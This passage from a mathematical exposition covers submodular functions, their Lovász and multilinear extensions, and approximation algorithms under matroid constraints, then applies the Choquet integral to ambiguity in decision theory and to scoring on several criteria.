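The algorithm keeps a region of the cube that contains every minimiser. At the region's centre it computes a subgradient, which takes n look-ups, and cuts off a part where the extension must be higher. When the region becomes thin in some direction, the algorithm can deduce a rule such as "every minimiser that contains player u also contains player z". If such rules form a cycle, the players in it join or stay out together, so the algorithm treats them as one player. Earlier methods then started again with fewer players.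 Ene and Nguyen keep all the cuts, so they need only about n log n cuts in total.

The best lower bound for deterministic algorithms is on the order of n log n look-ups. It counts only look-ups, so it holds whether or not P equals NP. *Minimum s–t Cuts with Fewer Cut Queries* (2025) explains why a better bound is hard to find. Network cuts are the standard examples of submodular functions, but a nearly linear number of look-ups is enough to find the smallest cut in an undirected network, so those cuts cannot give a much higher bound.

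*Faster Algorithms for the Least-Core value and the Nucleolus in Convex Games* (2025) uses submodular minimisation as a subroutine. The nucleolus is the payoff vector p that minimises the largest v(S) − p(S) over coalitions S other than ∅ and N, then the next largest, and so on.

These guarantees assume that any coalition may object. If only coalitions of at most two players could object, it would not be enough to restrict the search to vectors whose coordinates sum to at most 2. The vector (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) meets this condition, but applying a common threshold to it selects either all four players or none. According to Jegelka, no relaxation is tight for constrained minimisation in general. Dughmi cites a proof that it is NP-hard to find the smallest cut that puts a given node on a side with at most k nodes. No fast algorithm can therefore solve this problem unless P = NP, meaning that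 every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve.

### Choosing a team

Now suppose that v is submodular and monotone, meaning that adding members never lowers a coalition's worth. The manager can choose only from certain feasible coalitions. They form a matroid if

- every part of a feasible coalition is feasible, including the empty coalition;
- whenever S and T are feasible and S has fewer members, some member of T outside S can join S and leave it feasible.

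A limit on the size of the team gives a matroid, and so does a separate limit for each department.

For example, suppose a team has two places, one open to candidate 1 or candidate 2 and the other only to candidate 3. Candidate 1 can do a job worth 1, candidate 3 can do 80 per cent of the same job, and candidate 2 can do a separate job worth 0.9. The best team is {2,3}, worth 1.7. A greedy manager, who repeatedly adds the candidate who adds the most worth, starts with candidate 1. That choice excludes candidate 2, and candidate 3 then adds nothing, so the team is worth 1. Marshall Fisher, George Nemhauser and Laurence Wolsey proved in the 1970s that the greedy rule always achieves at least half of the best worth under a matroid constraint.

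Let P be the set of all weighted averages of the corners for feasible coalitions. Here it consists of the participation vectors with x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1. L is a poor guide for climbing through P because it is convex when v is submodular, and a convex function can have many separate peaks. In the example,

L(x) = 0.8 · max(x₁, x₃) + 0.2x₁ + 0.9x₂.

As long as x₁ is larger than x₃, the slopes are (1, 0.9, 0), so the climb continues to raise x₁ rather than x₃ and ends with a worth of 1. A common threshold then never includes candidate 3 without candidate 1, so L does not show that one could replace the other.

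The concave closure v⁺, the highest expected worth for given joining probabilities, suits maximisation because it is concave, but it is hard to evaluate. Dughmi shows this with network cuts, where v(S) is the number of links between S and everyone else. The highest value of v⁺ over vectors whose coordinates sum to between 1 and n − 1 is the size of the largest cut. Standard methods for maximising concave functions could find it if v⁺ were quick to evaluate, but finding it is NP-hard. Ramachandra reports that evaluating v⁺ is NP-hard even for monotone submodular games. Both results rule out polynomial-time evaluation only if P ≠ NP.

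### Continuous greedy

Evaluating F poses no such problem, because we can estimate it well by sampling. In a submodular game, no mixed second derivative of F is positive, so F is concave along any line on which no coordinate decreases.

The continuous greedy method of Călinescu and colleagues starts at x = 0 and moves for one unit of time, always in the direction z in P with the largest slope, Σ zᵢ · ∂F/∂xᵢ. In a matroid, this direction is easy to find by going through the players in decreasing order of ∂F/∂xᵢ and including each one that keeps the coalition feasible. The final vector is an average of the directions used, so it lies in P.

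To see how fast F rises, let S* be the best feasible coalition. From the current x, consider raising every member of S* to full participation. The required increase z has zᵢ = 1 − xᵢ for members of S* and 0 for everyone else. It lies in P, because lowering coordinates keeps a vector in P. F(x + z) is at least v(S*), because F never falls as coordinates rise. And since F is concave from x to x + z, its initial slope is at least its total rise:

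Σ zᵢ · ∂F/∂xᵢ ≥ F(x + z) − F(x) ≥ v(S*) − F(x).

The method doesn't know S*, but the direction it chooses is at least as steep, so

dF/dt ≥ v(S*) − F.

The shortfall v(S*) − F therefore shrinks at a rate at least equal to its own size. It starts at v(S*), so after one unit of time it is at most v(S*)/e, and F is at least (1 − 1/e) · v(S*), or about 63 per cent of v(S*). A computer has to take finite steps, and with T equal steps the factor is 1 − (1 − 1/T)^T, less an error that Jegelka shows is proportional to 1/T.

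In the hiring example,

F(x) = x₁ + 0.9x₂ + 0.8x₃ − 0.8x₁x₃.

The method first raises candidates 1 and 3 together. The slope for candidate 1 is 1 − 0.8x₃, so it falls as x₃ grows. At t = 0.125 it reaches 0.9, and the method switches from candidate 1 to candidate 2. It ends at (0.125, 0.875, 1), where F is 1.6125, or 95 per cent of the best worth. The result differs because candidates are now drawn independently, so candidate 3 sometimes appears without candidate 1.

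### Rounding to a coalition

The final vector may still be fractional. Pipage rounding turns it into a coalition without lowering F. This works because, in a submodular game, F is convex when xᵢ rises and xⱼ falls by the same amount, so its highest value along such a line segment is at one of the two ends.

With a limit for each department, we pick two fractional players in the same department, then raise one and lower the other by the same amount until one of them reaches 0 or 1. This keeps the department's total the same, and at least one of the two directions doesn't lower F. If only one fractional player is left in a department, we raise that player to 1, which is possible because the limit is a whole number. In the hiring example, lowering candidate 1 and raising candidate 2 gives (0, 1, 1), the best team.

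For a general matroid, a trade may also stop because it reaches another constraint. Dughmi shows that trading can then continue within a smaller group of players, and that n² trades are enough. The resulting team is still worth at least 63 per cent as much as the best one, apart from small errors from sampling and finite steps.

### How much independence loses

The same factor limits how far F can fall below the concave closure. In the game where every nonempty coalition is worth 1, let each of n players join with probability 1/n. Under a common threshold, either all of them join or none do, so L = 1/n. If they join independently, somebody joins with probability F = 1 − (1 − 1/n)ⁿ. The best arrangement has exactly one player join each time, so v⁺ = 1.

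| Players | L | F | v⁺ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.651 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.634 | 1 |
| Limit as n grows | 0 | 1 − 1/e ≈ 0.632 | 1 |

F is never a smaller share of v⁺ than this limit when v is monotone and submodular. To prove it, we follow F along the straight line from 0 to x. At the point tx, the argument for S* applies to any coalition S and shows that the slopes of its members add up to at least v(S) − F(tx). Now average this over the coalitions in the best distribution for x. Player i belongs to the coalition with probability xᵢ, so

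Σ xᵢ · ∂F/∂xᵢ ≥ v⁺(x) − F(tx).

The left side is the rate at which F rises along the line, and the shortfall again shrinks to at most 1/e of its starting size.

Agrawal and colleagues called the ratio v⁺/F the correlation gap, though *Combinatorial Prophet Inequalities* (2016) credits the bound to earlier work by Călinescu and colleagues. Some later papers, including *Submodular Function Maximization via the Multilinear Relaxation and Contention Resolution Schemes* (2011), use the inverse, F/v⁺. Husić and colleagues prove better bounds for games in which v(S) is the size of the largest feasible coalition inside S.

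The bound fails if adding a player can lower a coalition's value. Suppose that in a two-player game, player 1 alone earns 1 and every other coalition earns nothing. At (0.01, 0.99), v⁺ is 0.01, because player 1 can join exactly when player 2 stays away, but F is only 0.0001. *On Submodular Prophet Inequalities and Correlation Gap* (2021) gives the bound F ≥ (1 − q)(1 − 1/e) · v⁺ for non-negative submodular games in which no player joins with probability above q.

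### The best guarantees and their limits

For monotone submodular games, the fastest known method no longer uses F. The algorithm in Terao's *Nearly-Linear Query Algorithm for Submodular Maximization subject to a Matroid Constraint* (2026) comes within any chosen ε of the factor 1 − 1/e. The number of times it looks up a coalition's worth or feasibility is proportional to n, apart from powers of log n and 1/ε. It improves a team by swapping members. To score a swap, it gives each member one of about 1/ε colours, then takes a weighted sum, over all combinations of colours, of the worth of the members with those colours. The score reflects what a member would add if some of the others were missing.

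Nemhauser and Wolsey proved in 1978 that an algorithm needs exponentially many look-ups to guarantee a factor that exceeds 1 − 1/e by any fixed amount, even when the only constraint is a limit on team size. *Stronger Hardness for Submodular Maximization Subject to a Matroid Constraint* (Feldman and Kuhnle, 2026) describes a later technique of Vondrák's that gives the same limit from the game in the table.

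The construction starts with a team that has only one place. It replaces each of the n players with a large group of identical copies, shuffles all the copies, and allows teams up to the size of one group. A team's worth is F evaluated at the share of each group it contains, so one complete group is worth 1. But an algorithm that can't tell the groups apart will almost always look up teams with nearly equal shares of every group. A feasible team with equal shares is worth at most 1 − (1 − 1/n)ⁿ. A small adjustment to the worths ensures that these look-ups give no information about the groups.

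This limit comes from counting queries, so it would hold even if P equalled NP, but it applies only to algorithms that learn about v by looking up worths. Someone choosing k billboards to reach the most people may instead have a full list of who passes each one. Vondrák (2010) notes that 1 − 1/e is still the best possible factor for this problem unless P = NP. He also shows that the guarantee improves when returns diminish less. If every player always adds at least 1 − c times what they earn alone, the factor is (1 − e⁻ᶜ)/c, or about 79 per cent for c = 1/2.

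If adding a member can lower a coalition's worth, but worths are never negative, the limits on the approximation factor are lower. In a game where two players earn 1 when exactly one of them takes part, equal shares a of both give F = 2a(1 − a), which is at most 1/2. The copying argument therefore rules out any factor above 1/2, even when every coalition is feasible. Iyer and Bilmes report that a simple randomised algorithm achieves 1/2 in that case.

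A gap remains under a matroid constraint, where the best guarantee is 2√3 − 3 (about 0.4641), less any chosen ε, from Aggarwal and Du (2026), *A (2√3 − 3)-Approximation for Online and Offline Non-Monotone DR-Submodular Maximization*. Continuous greedy loses its guarantee here because raising the members of S* to full participation may lower F. Aggarwal and Du instead shrink every coordinate by a fixed formula, which keeps each player's probability of joining at or below 0.54 before rounding.

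Aggarwal and Lu (2026) prove in *Geometry-Dependent Online and Offline Approximation for Non-Monotone DR-Submodular Maximization* that no algorithm with polynomially many look-ups can guarantee more than about 0.4704. Feldman and Kuhnle independently reached 8/17, about 0.4706, the first improvement in 15 years on the earlier limit of 0.478. They state their result in terms of running time, but it also rests only on the number of look-ups, which can't exceed the number of steps an algorithm takes.

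## Choice under uncertainty: the Choquet integral as expected utility

In decision theory, the players are states of the world, such as the possible colours of a ball drawn from an urn, and the capacity v(E) measures how strongly a person believes that the event E will happen. An act is any option, such as a bet or an investment, and has a consequence in each state. If uₛ is the utility of the consequence in state s, the value of the act is the Choquet integral L(u), where u is the vector of these utilities.

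The states that reach the common threshold t are those in which the act yields a utility of at least t, so the value of v on this set measures the person's confidence of doing at least that well. If v is an ordinary probability, the Choquet integral is the expected utility. Choquet expected utility applies the same integral to any capacity.

Karni, Maccheroni and Marinacci (2022), in *David Schmeidler’s contributions to decision theory*, trace the idea to a thought experiment about two coins. One has landed heads in about half of many tosses, and the other has never been tested. By symmetry, a person may judge heads and tails equally likely for both coins, and expected utility then ranks bets on the two coins equally. Yet it seems reasonable to prefer betting on the tested coin. A capacity can express this preference by giving heads and tails 0.5 each for the tested coin but, say, 0.4 each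 for the untested one.

### Ellsberg's urn

Daniel Ellsberg proposed the best-known example in 1961. An urn holds 90 balls, 30 red and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Someone draws one ball, and a winning bet pays $100. Machina and Siniscalchi (2013), in *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion*, report that people typically prefer a bet on red to a bet on black, and a bet on black or yellow to a bet on red or yellow. In both cases they choose the bet with a known chance of winning.

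| The bet wins on | Chance of winning | Capacity v |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Black | Between 0 and 2/3 | 1/4 |
| Red or yellow | Between 1/3 and 1 | 7/12 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 |

No additive probability p is consistent with both choices. The first requires p(R) > p(B), but the second requires p(B) + p(Y) > p(R) + p(Y), and so p(B) > p(R).

The capacity in the table does produce these preferences. By symmetry, it also assigns 1/4 to yellow and 7/12 to red or black. If $100 has utility 1 and nothing has utility 0, the Choquet integral of each bet is the capacity of its winning event. A bet on red is therefore worth more than a bet on black (1/3 versus 1/4), and a bet on black or yellow is worth more than a bet on red or yellow (2/3 versus 7/12).

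These choices violate the sure-thing principle of Leonard Savage, who founded the standard theory of subjective expected utility. Under this principle, changing a payoff that two acts share doesn't change which act is better. Here the acts share the payoff for yellow, which is $0 in the first pair of bets and $100 in the second. But adding black raises the capacity by 5/12 when the bet already wins on yellow, and by only 1/4 when it doesn't yet win on any color. Black and yellow are complements because a bet that wins on both doesn't depend on their proportions.

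The only non-zero dividends are those of the three colours and of the pair {B, Y}, so

L(u) = u_R/3 + u_B/4 + u_Y/4 + min(u_B, u_Y)/6.

The last term gives "black or yellow" a weight of 1/6 and uses the worse of the two outcomes. *Additive representations of non-additive measures and the Choquet integral* (1994) describes the Choquet integral as this kind of average over minima for every totally monotone capacity, meaning one with no negative dividends.

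Many capacities are consistent with Ellsberg's choices. Karni and colleagues give black and yellow 0 each, which represents complete ignorance about their proportions. Barnett and Ding, in *Expected Utility Maximization Under Weakened Assumptions Consistent with Behavioral Economics*, give them 1/6 each. The capacity in the table is a mixture, with weight 3/4 on an ordinary probability of 1/3 per colour and 1/4 on complete ignorance. Barnett and Ding's capacity puts weight 1/2 on each. Any positive weight on ignorance leads to the same two choices, so to measure the weight we have to ask the person more questions, such as what known chance of winning they consider as good as a bet on black.

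### Why comonotone additivity leads to the Choquet integral

The Choquet integral is one of many ways to value acts using a capacity. Schmeidler (1986), in *Integral representation without additivity*, singled it out by its additivity on comonotone acts. Two acts are comonotone if they never rank two states in opposite ways. If a rule I gives every utility vector a value, never gives a lower value when a utility rises, and satisfies I(u + z) = I(u) + I(z) whenever u and z are comonotone, and if an act with utility 1 in every state has value 1, then I is the Choquet integral for some capacity.

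The capacity has to be v(E) = I(1_E), where 1_E is the act with utility 1 on E and 0 elsewhere. Monotonicity ensures that v never falls as E grows.

A bet that pays r > 0 instead of 1 if E occurs has value I(r · 1_E) = r · v(E). Any act u is comonotone with itself, so I(2u) = 2I(u), and repeating the step gives I(ru) = r · I(u) for every positive fraction r. If r is irrational, then by monotonicity I(r · 1_E) lies between the values for fractions just below and just above r, which converge to r · v(E) as the fractions approach r.

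Now cut a non-negative vector u into its layers, (aₖ − aₖ₊₁) · 1_{Sₖ}. All of the layers rank the states in the same order as u, apart from ties, so we can add them one at a time and apply comonotone additivity at each step. This gives

I(u) = Σ (aₖ − aₖ₊₁) · v(Sₖ) = L(u).

If some utilities are negative, we first add a constant to all of them. A constant act is comonotone with every act, so adding one raises I by that constant. Schmeidler's version assumes continuity instead of monotonicity.

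### From preferences to a capacity

The 1986 theorem starts from numerical values, but an observer sees only choices. Schmeidler (1989), in *Subjective Probability and Expected Utility without Additivity*, therefore starts from preferences. The consequence of an act in each state can be a lottery with known probabilities, so one can mix two acts by tossing a coin to decide which one applies. The theorem has five axioms:

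- The person can rank all acts, and the ranking is transitive.
- The ranking is continuous in the mixing probabilities.
- An act with consequences at least as good in every state is at least as good overall.
- The person is not indifferent between all acts.
- **Comonotonic independence:** if f is better than g, and f, g and h are pairwise comonotone, then mixing f with h is better than mixing g with h in the same proportions.

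Under these axioms, the person ranks acts by the Choquet integral of their utilities. The capacity is unique, and the utility function is unique up to the choice of zero and unit. Constant acts are comonotone, so for them the last axiom is the ordinary independence axiom of expected utility, which yields the utility function. Every other act is then assigned the utility of an equally good constant act. The last axiom makes these values additive for comonotone acts, and the 1986 theorem then gives the capacity.

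Ordinary independence applies to all acts, and the urn shows why that is too strong. The bet on red is better than the bet on black, but mixing each equally with a bet on yellow reverses the order, since the red mixture has value 7/24 and the black mixture has value 1/3. The bet on yellow hedges the bet on black but not the bet on red, because fewer black balls mean more yellow ones. Choosing between black and yellow with a fair coin therefore gives a 1/3 chance of winning whatever the urn contains.

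Mixing an act with a comonotone one provides no such hedge. A bet on black and a bet on "red or black" both do worst when the ball is yellow, and having fewer black balls makes both less likely to win. Their equal mixture has utilities (1/2, 1, 0) for red, black and yellow, and value 5/12, halfway between 1/4 and 7/12. Mixing acts that are not comonotone can also fail to provide a hedge. The equal mixture of the bets on red and on black is worth 7/24, the average of 1/3 and 1/4, because the pair {R, B} has a dividend of 0.

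The theorem relies on lotteries with known probabilities, which many real decisions don't offer. Gilboa derives the same formula in Savage's style, using only subjective beliefs. Wakker (1989), in *Continuous Subjective Expected Utility with Non-Additive Probabilities*, does so for finitely many states by requiring continuous utility, but the main axiom is less intuitive. It requires comparisons of the strength of preference between consequences to come out the same in any state, as long as each comparison involves only comonotone acts.

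Wakker also finds that if only one state matters under each ranking of the states, choices between acts reveal which consequences a person prefers, but not by how much. The capacity then takes only the values 0 and 1. The glove game is an example, since its extension min(x₁, max(x₂, x₃)) always equals the utility in a single state.

### The worst probability in the core

Schmeidler defines uncertainty aversion as a weak preference for hedging, meaning that if a person is indifferent between two acts, any mixture of them is at least as good as either. Under Choquet expected utility, a person is uncertainty averse exactly when the capacity is supermodular, which is also the condition for L to be concave.

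If a capacity is supermodular, then by the minimum formula for games, the value of each act is its lowest expected utility over the core, whose members are now probabilities. In the urn, the core requires p(R) ≥ 1/3 and p(B) + p(Y) ≥ 2/3, so p(R) is exactly 1/3. p(B) and p(Y) must each be at least 1/4, so the core is the set of points (p(R), p(B), p(Y)) on the line segment from (1/3, 1/4, 5/12) to (1/3, 5/12, 1/4).

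The bet on black is worth 1/4 because its worst probability gives black 1/4. The bet on red or yellow is worth 7/12 because its worst probability gives black 5/12. Each act has its own worst case, so the person has not decided that black is rare. The segment corresponds to between 22.5 and 37.5 black balls, although the urn could contain anything from 0 to 60. The segment therefore depends on the person's caution as well as on what they know.

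When people are cautious in this way, uncertainty about the odds can have the opposite effect to risk. Barnett and Ding describe a job-search model by Kiyohiko Nishimura and Hiroyuki Ozaki in which more risk in the wage offers raises the lowest wage a worker will accept, while more uncertainty about the odds lowers it.

Itzhak Gilboa and Schmeidler also proposed maxmin expected utility, which starts from a set of probabilities and values each act at its lowest expected utility over the set. The set can contain information that a capacity can't represent. Suppose that another urn has equal numbers of black and yellow balls, and that between 1/4 and 1/2 of its balls are red. An act with utilities (1, 2, 0) for red, black and yellow has an expected utility of 1 whatever the share of red balls, because black and yellow are equally likely and their utilities average 1. Maxmin expected utility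 therefore values the act at 1.

The natural capacity gives each event its lowest possible probability, so v(R or B) = 5/8 and v(B) = 1/4, and the Choquet integral of the act is only 7/8. This capacity bounds the probability of each event but does not record that black and yellow are equally likely. However, Choquet expected utility can describe people who like ambiguity, whom the maxmin rule excludes. For a submodular capacity, L is the highest expected utility over the probabilities that give each event E at most v(E).

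### Distorted probabilities and prospect theory

When people know the probabilities, a capacity can still describe how they weight them. In John Quiggin's rank-dependent utility (1982), v(E) = w(P(E)), where P is the known probability and w is an increasing function with w(0) = 0 and w(1) = 1. The theory is called rank-dependent because the weight on an outcome depends on its rank. The weight is w(the chance of doing at least this well) minus w(the chance of doing better). Menahem Yaari's dual theory (1987) is the special case in which utility is linear in money.

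Rank-dependent utility can explain the Allais paradox. Many people prefer $1 million for certain to a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of $5 million, an 89 per cent chance of $1 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Yet they also prefer a 10 per cent chance of $5 million to an 11 per cent chance of $1 million. Expected utility rules out this combination of preferences, because the second choice is the first with an 89 per cent chance of $1 million replaced by nothing in both options.

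Suppose $0, $1 million and $5 million have utilities 0, 1 and 2, and w(p) = p². The sure million is worth 1 and the gamble is worth 0.99² + 0.1² = 0.9901. In the second pair, the chance of $5 million is worth 2 × 0.1² = 0.02 and the chance of $1 million is worth 0.11² = 0.0121. Both usual choices follow, because w gives the gamble's 1 per cent chance of nothing a weight of about 2 per cent.

Distorting a single probability can't explain the choices in Ellsberg's urn experiment. Since w is increasing, v(R) > v(B) requires P(R) > P(B), and the second choice again requires the reverse. Explaining both choices requires a capacity that is not a function of any one probability.

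Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's cumulative prospect theory (1992) divides outcomes into gains and losses relative to a reference point. It applies one Choquet integral to the gains and another to the sizes of the losses, possibly with a different capacity, and subtracts the second from the first. According to Barnett and Ding's summary, the theory describes people as taking risks when gains are unlikely or losses are likely, and avoiding risks when gains are likely or losses are unlikely.

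Weighting alone can produce this pattern. Suppose utility is linear and a person weights a 5 per cent chance as 10 per cent and a 95 per cent chance as 85 per cent, for both gains and losses. A 5 per cent chance of winning $100 is then worth $10, more than a sure $5, so the person buys the lottery ticket. A 5 per cent chance of losing $100 feels like losing $10, so the person also buys insurance for $5. A 95 per cent chance of winning or losing $100 is weighted as only $85, so the person takes a sure gain of $95 over the gamble but gambles to avoid a sure loss of $95.

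### Machina's counterexamples

With only two prizes, Choquet expected utility ranks bets by v(E), where E is the event that wins the better prize, and can fit any ranking of events that respects inclusion. Bets like Ellsberg's therefore hardly test the formula. Machina (2009), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Rank-Dependence Axioms*, devised harder tests with more than two prizes.

Siniscalchi (2008), in *Machina’s Reflection Example and VEU Preferences*, sets out one of them. Half of the balls in an urn carry the number 1 or 2, and the other half carry 3 or 4. Nobody knows the proportions within either half. The acts pay as follows:

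| Act | Ball 1 | Ball 2 | Ball 3 | Ball 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | $4,000 | $8,000 | $4,000 | $0 |
| f₂ | $4,000 | $4,000 | $8,000 | $0 |
| f₃ | $0 | $8,000 | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| f₄ | $0 | $4,000 | $8,000 | $4,000 |

Act f₄ is f₁ with the four payoffs in reverse order, and f₃ is f₂ reversed. The information about the two halves is the same, so f₁ and f₄ should be equally good, and so should f₂ and f₃. Someone who prefers f₂ to f₁ should therefore prefer f₃ to f₄.

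Choquet expected utility doesn't allow this. Let $8,000 have utility 1, $4,000 utility a and $0 utility 0. Then

L(f₁) = a · v({1,2,3}) + (1 − a) · v({2}) and L(f₂) = a · v({1,2,3}) + (1 − a) · v({3}).

The only change for f₃ and f₄ is that {2,3,4} replaces {1,2,3} in both. The two values differ by (1 − a) · (v({2}) − v({3})) in each pair, so a person who prefers f₂ to f₁ must prefer f₄ to f₃. This is an instance of tail-separability, which means that if two acts have the same lower layers, replacing those layers with other common ones doesn't change which act is better. Combined with the symmetry, it makes all four acts equally good.

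The preference for f₂ is easy to understand, because f₂ pays $4,000 on both ball 1 and ball 2, so only the proportions of balls 3 and 4 matter. The value of f₁ depends on the proportions in both halves. *Betting on Machina's reflection example* reports an experiment in which over 70 per cent of subjects violated tail-separability. Indifferent subjects choosing at random within each pair would violate it half the time, so indifference alone is unlikely to explain the result.

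Machina's other example uses 50 balls marked 1 or 2 and 51 marked 3 or 4. One act pays $8,000 on balls marked 1 or 2, a second pays $8,000 on balls marked 1 or 3, and each pays $4,000 otherwise. The second has a slight advantage from the extra ball, but its chance of paying $8,000 is ambiguous, so a cautious person may choose the first. If the payoff on balls marked 1 rises to $12,000 and the payoff on balls marked 4 falls to $0 in both acts, then both are ambiguous, and the extra ball may lead the same person to choose the second. Choquet expected utility requires the same choice in both cases, because both comparisons depend only on whether v({1,2}) exceeds v({1,3}).

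Replacing the capacity with a set of probabilities, as maxmin expected utility does, doesn't explain a preference for f₂ over f₁ in the reflection example either. For every probability that gives each half of the urn 1/2, the expected utility of f₁ is a times that of f₂ plus 1 − a times that of f₃. By symmetry, f₂ and f₃ have the same minimum expected utility, so the minimum for f₁ can't be lower. Maxmin expected utility therefore ranks f₁, which spreads the ambiguity over two sources, at least as high as f₂, while many people prefer to have all the ambiguity in one place.

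*Ambiguity Models and the Machina Paradoxes* (Baillon, L'Haridon and Placido, 2011) shows that Machina's examples conflict with four other popular models, including maxmin expected utility and the smooth model. The smooth model averages a transformed expected utility over possible probabilities. Siniscalchi notes that it fails on the reflection example when it is ambiguity-averse by its own definition.

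Siniscalchi's reply uses vector expected utility, which starts from the expected utility under a baseline probability and subtracts a penalty for exposure to each source of ambiguity. If $4,000 has utility 2 and $8,000 has utility 4, all four acts have a baseline of 2. Exposure to each half of the urn is a quarter of the utility difference between its two numbers, so f₁ has an exposure of 1/2 to each half, while f₂ has 0 to one half and 1 to the other. With a penalty of ½(√(1 + exposure) − 1) per source, f₁ is worth 1.775 and f₂ is worth 1.793. The total penalty is smaller for f₂ because the penalty grows more slowly as exposure rises, so one exposure of 1 is penalized less than two of 1/2.

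A drawback of the reply is that these preferences violate Schmeidler's uncertainty aversion, though they satisfy a weaker definition. The model also doesn't predict the result, because a penalty that grows at an increasing rate would make f₁ better, and a proportional one would make all four acts equally good.

### Lehrer's concave integral

Another response keeps the capacity but changes the integral. Lehrer's *A new integral for capacities* (2009) proposes the concave integral, which splits an act into bets on events in the way that gives the highest total value. This integral is the function U of Shapley and Shubik's direct market, with events in place of coalitions and utilities in place of participation levels. Even and Lehrer's *Decomposition-integral* (2014) treats the Choquet and concave integrals as the highest value over a permitted set of decompositions. The Choquet integral permits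 only decompositions into nested events, while the concave integral permits any decomposition into events.

The difference matters when someone knows the probabilities of overlapping events. Suppose two coins are fair, but a hidden mechanism may link their tosses. Let v(E) be the lowest probability of E over all possible links, and consider an act that gives one unit of utility for each head. Its expected utility is 1 whatever the link. The Choquet integral splits the act into "at least one head", which has capacity 1/2 because the coins may always match, and "two heads", which has capacity 0 because they may never match, so it gives a total of 1/2. Lehrer's integral can instead split the act into a bet on heads for each coin, each worth 1/2, which gives the correct total of 1.

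As in the direct market, the two integrals agree when the capacity is supermodular, as it is for Ellsberg's urn. The concave integral is less suitable for people who like ambiguity. Suppose a person knows that 60 of the 90 balls are black or yellow, and so gives the pair a weight of 2/3, but gives each color alone 5/12. The Choquet integral values a bet on black or yellow at the known probability, 2/3, while the concave integral values it at 5/12 + 5/12 = 5/6.

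### Why the multilinear extension is not used

The multilinear extension F would build a random event by including each state independently, with probability equal to the act's utility in that state. This has no meaning for a choice under uncertainty, because exactly one state occurs and the utilities measure how good the outcomes are, not the probability that a state belongs to an event. The events that L uses are meaningful because each is the set of states in which the act reaches some level of utility.

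F also gives the wrong value to acts that involve no uncertainty. For the urn, F replaces min(u_B, u_Y) in the formula for L with the product u_B · u_Y, so an act with utility 1/2 whatever the colour has value 11/24 instead of 1/2.

The ranking of acts under the multilinear extension F depends on the unit in which we measure utility. If winning has utility t and losing has utility 0, F gives a bet on black or yellow the value t/2 + t²/6, and a bet on red or black the value 7t/12. The first bet is better when t = 1, the two are equal when t = 1/2, and the second is better when t = 1/4. The unit of utility is arbitrary, so changing it should not affect any choice. Under the Lovász extension L, changing the unit multiplies the values of both bets by the same positive number, so their order stays the same.

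## Scoring on several criteria: the two extensions as rival formulas

An employer who scores applicants on several criteria needs a rule for combining the scores into one mark. The criteria take the place of players, xᵢ is the score on criterion i, and the capacity v(S) gives the importance of each group S of criteria. Decision analysts have proposed both extensions as this rule. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's 1976 book on decisions with multiple objectives uses F, under the name multilinear utility function, and later researchers proposed L, under the name Choquet integral. Which formula is better depends mainly on what the scores mean.

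Grabisch and colleagues use two reference levels on each criterion. A neutral level, neither attractive nor repulsive, scores 0, and a good level, which fully satisfies the evaluator, scores 1. To find v(S), the analyst asks how attractive an option would be if it were good on the criteria in S and neutral on the rest. The overall score must match these answers, so the formula must extend v.

Their main example is the two-player game that showed how F can fail outside the cube. Each criterion alone is worth 0.9 and both together are worth 1, so the criteria are substitutes, with

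F = 0.9x₁ + 0.9x₂ − 0.8x₁x₂ and L = 0.9 · max(x₁, x₂) + 0.1 · min(x₁, x₂).

### Equal scores and changes of scale

An option that scores 0.5 on both criteria gets 0.7 from F and 0.5 from L. Grabisch and colleagues require the mark to be 0.5. Scoring the good level as 1 is only a convention. Any other positive number would do if it were the same for every criterion, and an option that is good on everything should then get that number as its mark. L always returns a common score unchanged, because v(N) = 1.

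A change of unit or zero should not affect the ranking of options either. L passes this test, because multiplying every score by r > 0 and adding s does the same to the mark. Under F, both kinds of change can reverse a ranking:

| Options compared | Marks under F | Marks under L |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) and (0.8, 0) | 0.70 and 0.72 | 0.50 and 0.72 |
| The same, all scores halved | 0.40 and 0.36 | 0.25 and 0.36 |
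| (0.4, 0.4) and (0.65, 0) | 0.592 and 0.585 | 0.40 and 0.585 |
| The same, 0.1 added to all scores | 0.700 and 0.705 | 0.50 and 0.685 |

A third requirement is that raising a score should never lower the mark. Both formulas meet it for scores between 0 and 1. But an option that is better than good scores above 1, and F can then fail the requirement. The slope of F in x₁ is 0.9 − 0.8x₂, which is negative when x₂ exceeds 1.125. This is why F falls to −1.8 at (3, 3), where L is 3.

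### Why the minimum replaces the product

Other formulas replace the product in F's dividend form with a different t-norm. A t-norm is an operation T on two numbers between 0 and 1 that gives the same result in any order and any grouping, never falls when one of the numbers rises, and satisfies T(a, 1) = a. The product and the minimum are both t-norms. So is max(0, a + b − 1), which gives the third extension that Tanino considers. All t-norms agree when each number is 0 or 1, so each t-norm gives an extension of v.

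The requirement on equal scores leaves only one. In the unanimity game of two criteria, the mark at (a, a) is T(a, a), which must equal a. For a ≤ b, this gives

a = T(a, a) ≤ T(a, b) ≤ T(a, 1) = a,

so T(a, b) is the smaller of the two numbers, and the formula is L.

Grabisch and colleagues note that other operations may exist if the condition T(a, 1) = a is dropped. One candidate takes the larger number if both are at least 0.5, and the smaller number otherwise. It returns equal scores unchanged. But in the example with weights of 0.9, the mark at (0.8, 0.49) is 0.769 and drops to 0.53 when the second score rises to 0.5. Casajus's uniqueness theorem excludes all such operations if raising a score must never lower the mark, whatever the capacity.

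Formulas that are not sums over dividends can still meet the requirements. One such formula takes the largest value of v(S) · min xᵢ over all groups S, where min xᵢ is the lowest score among the criteria in S. At (1, 0.5) it gives 0.9, while L gives 0.95. With the first score at 1, its result stays at 0.9 until the second score exceeds 0.9.

This rule fails one of the four conditions in Marichal's *Aggregation of interacting criteria by means of the discrete Choquet integral*, that the mark must be linear in the capacity. Marichal proves that L is the only formula that meets all four. The other three are that the mark never falls when a score rises, that it equals v(S) at the corner for S, and that replacing every score x with rx + s, where r > 0, changes the mark from m to rm + s.

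As in Casajus's theorem, we only need the mark for the unanimity game u_T. Let m be the lowest score in T, and let a and b be the lowest and highest scores overall.

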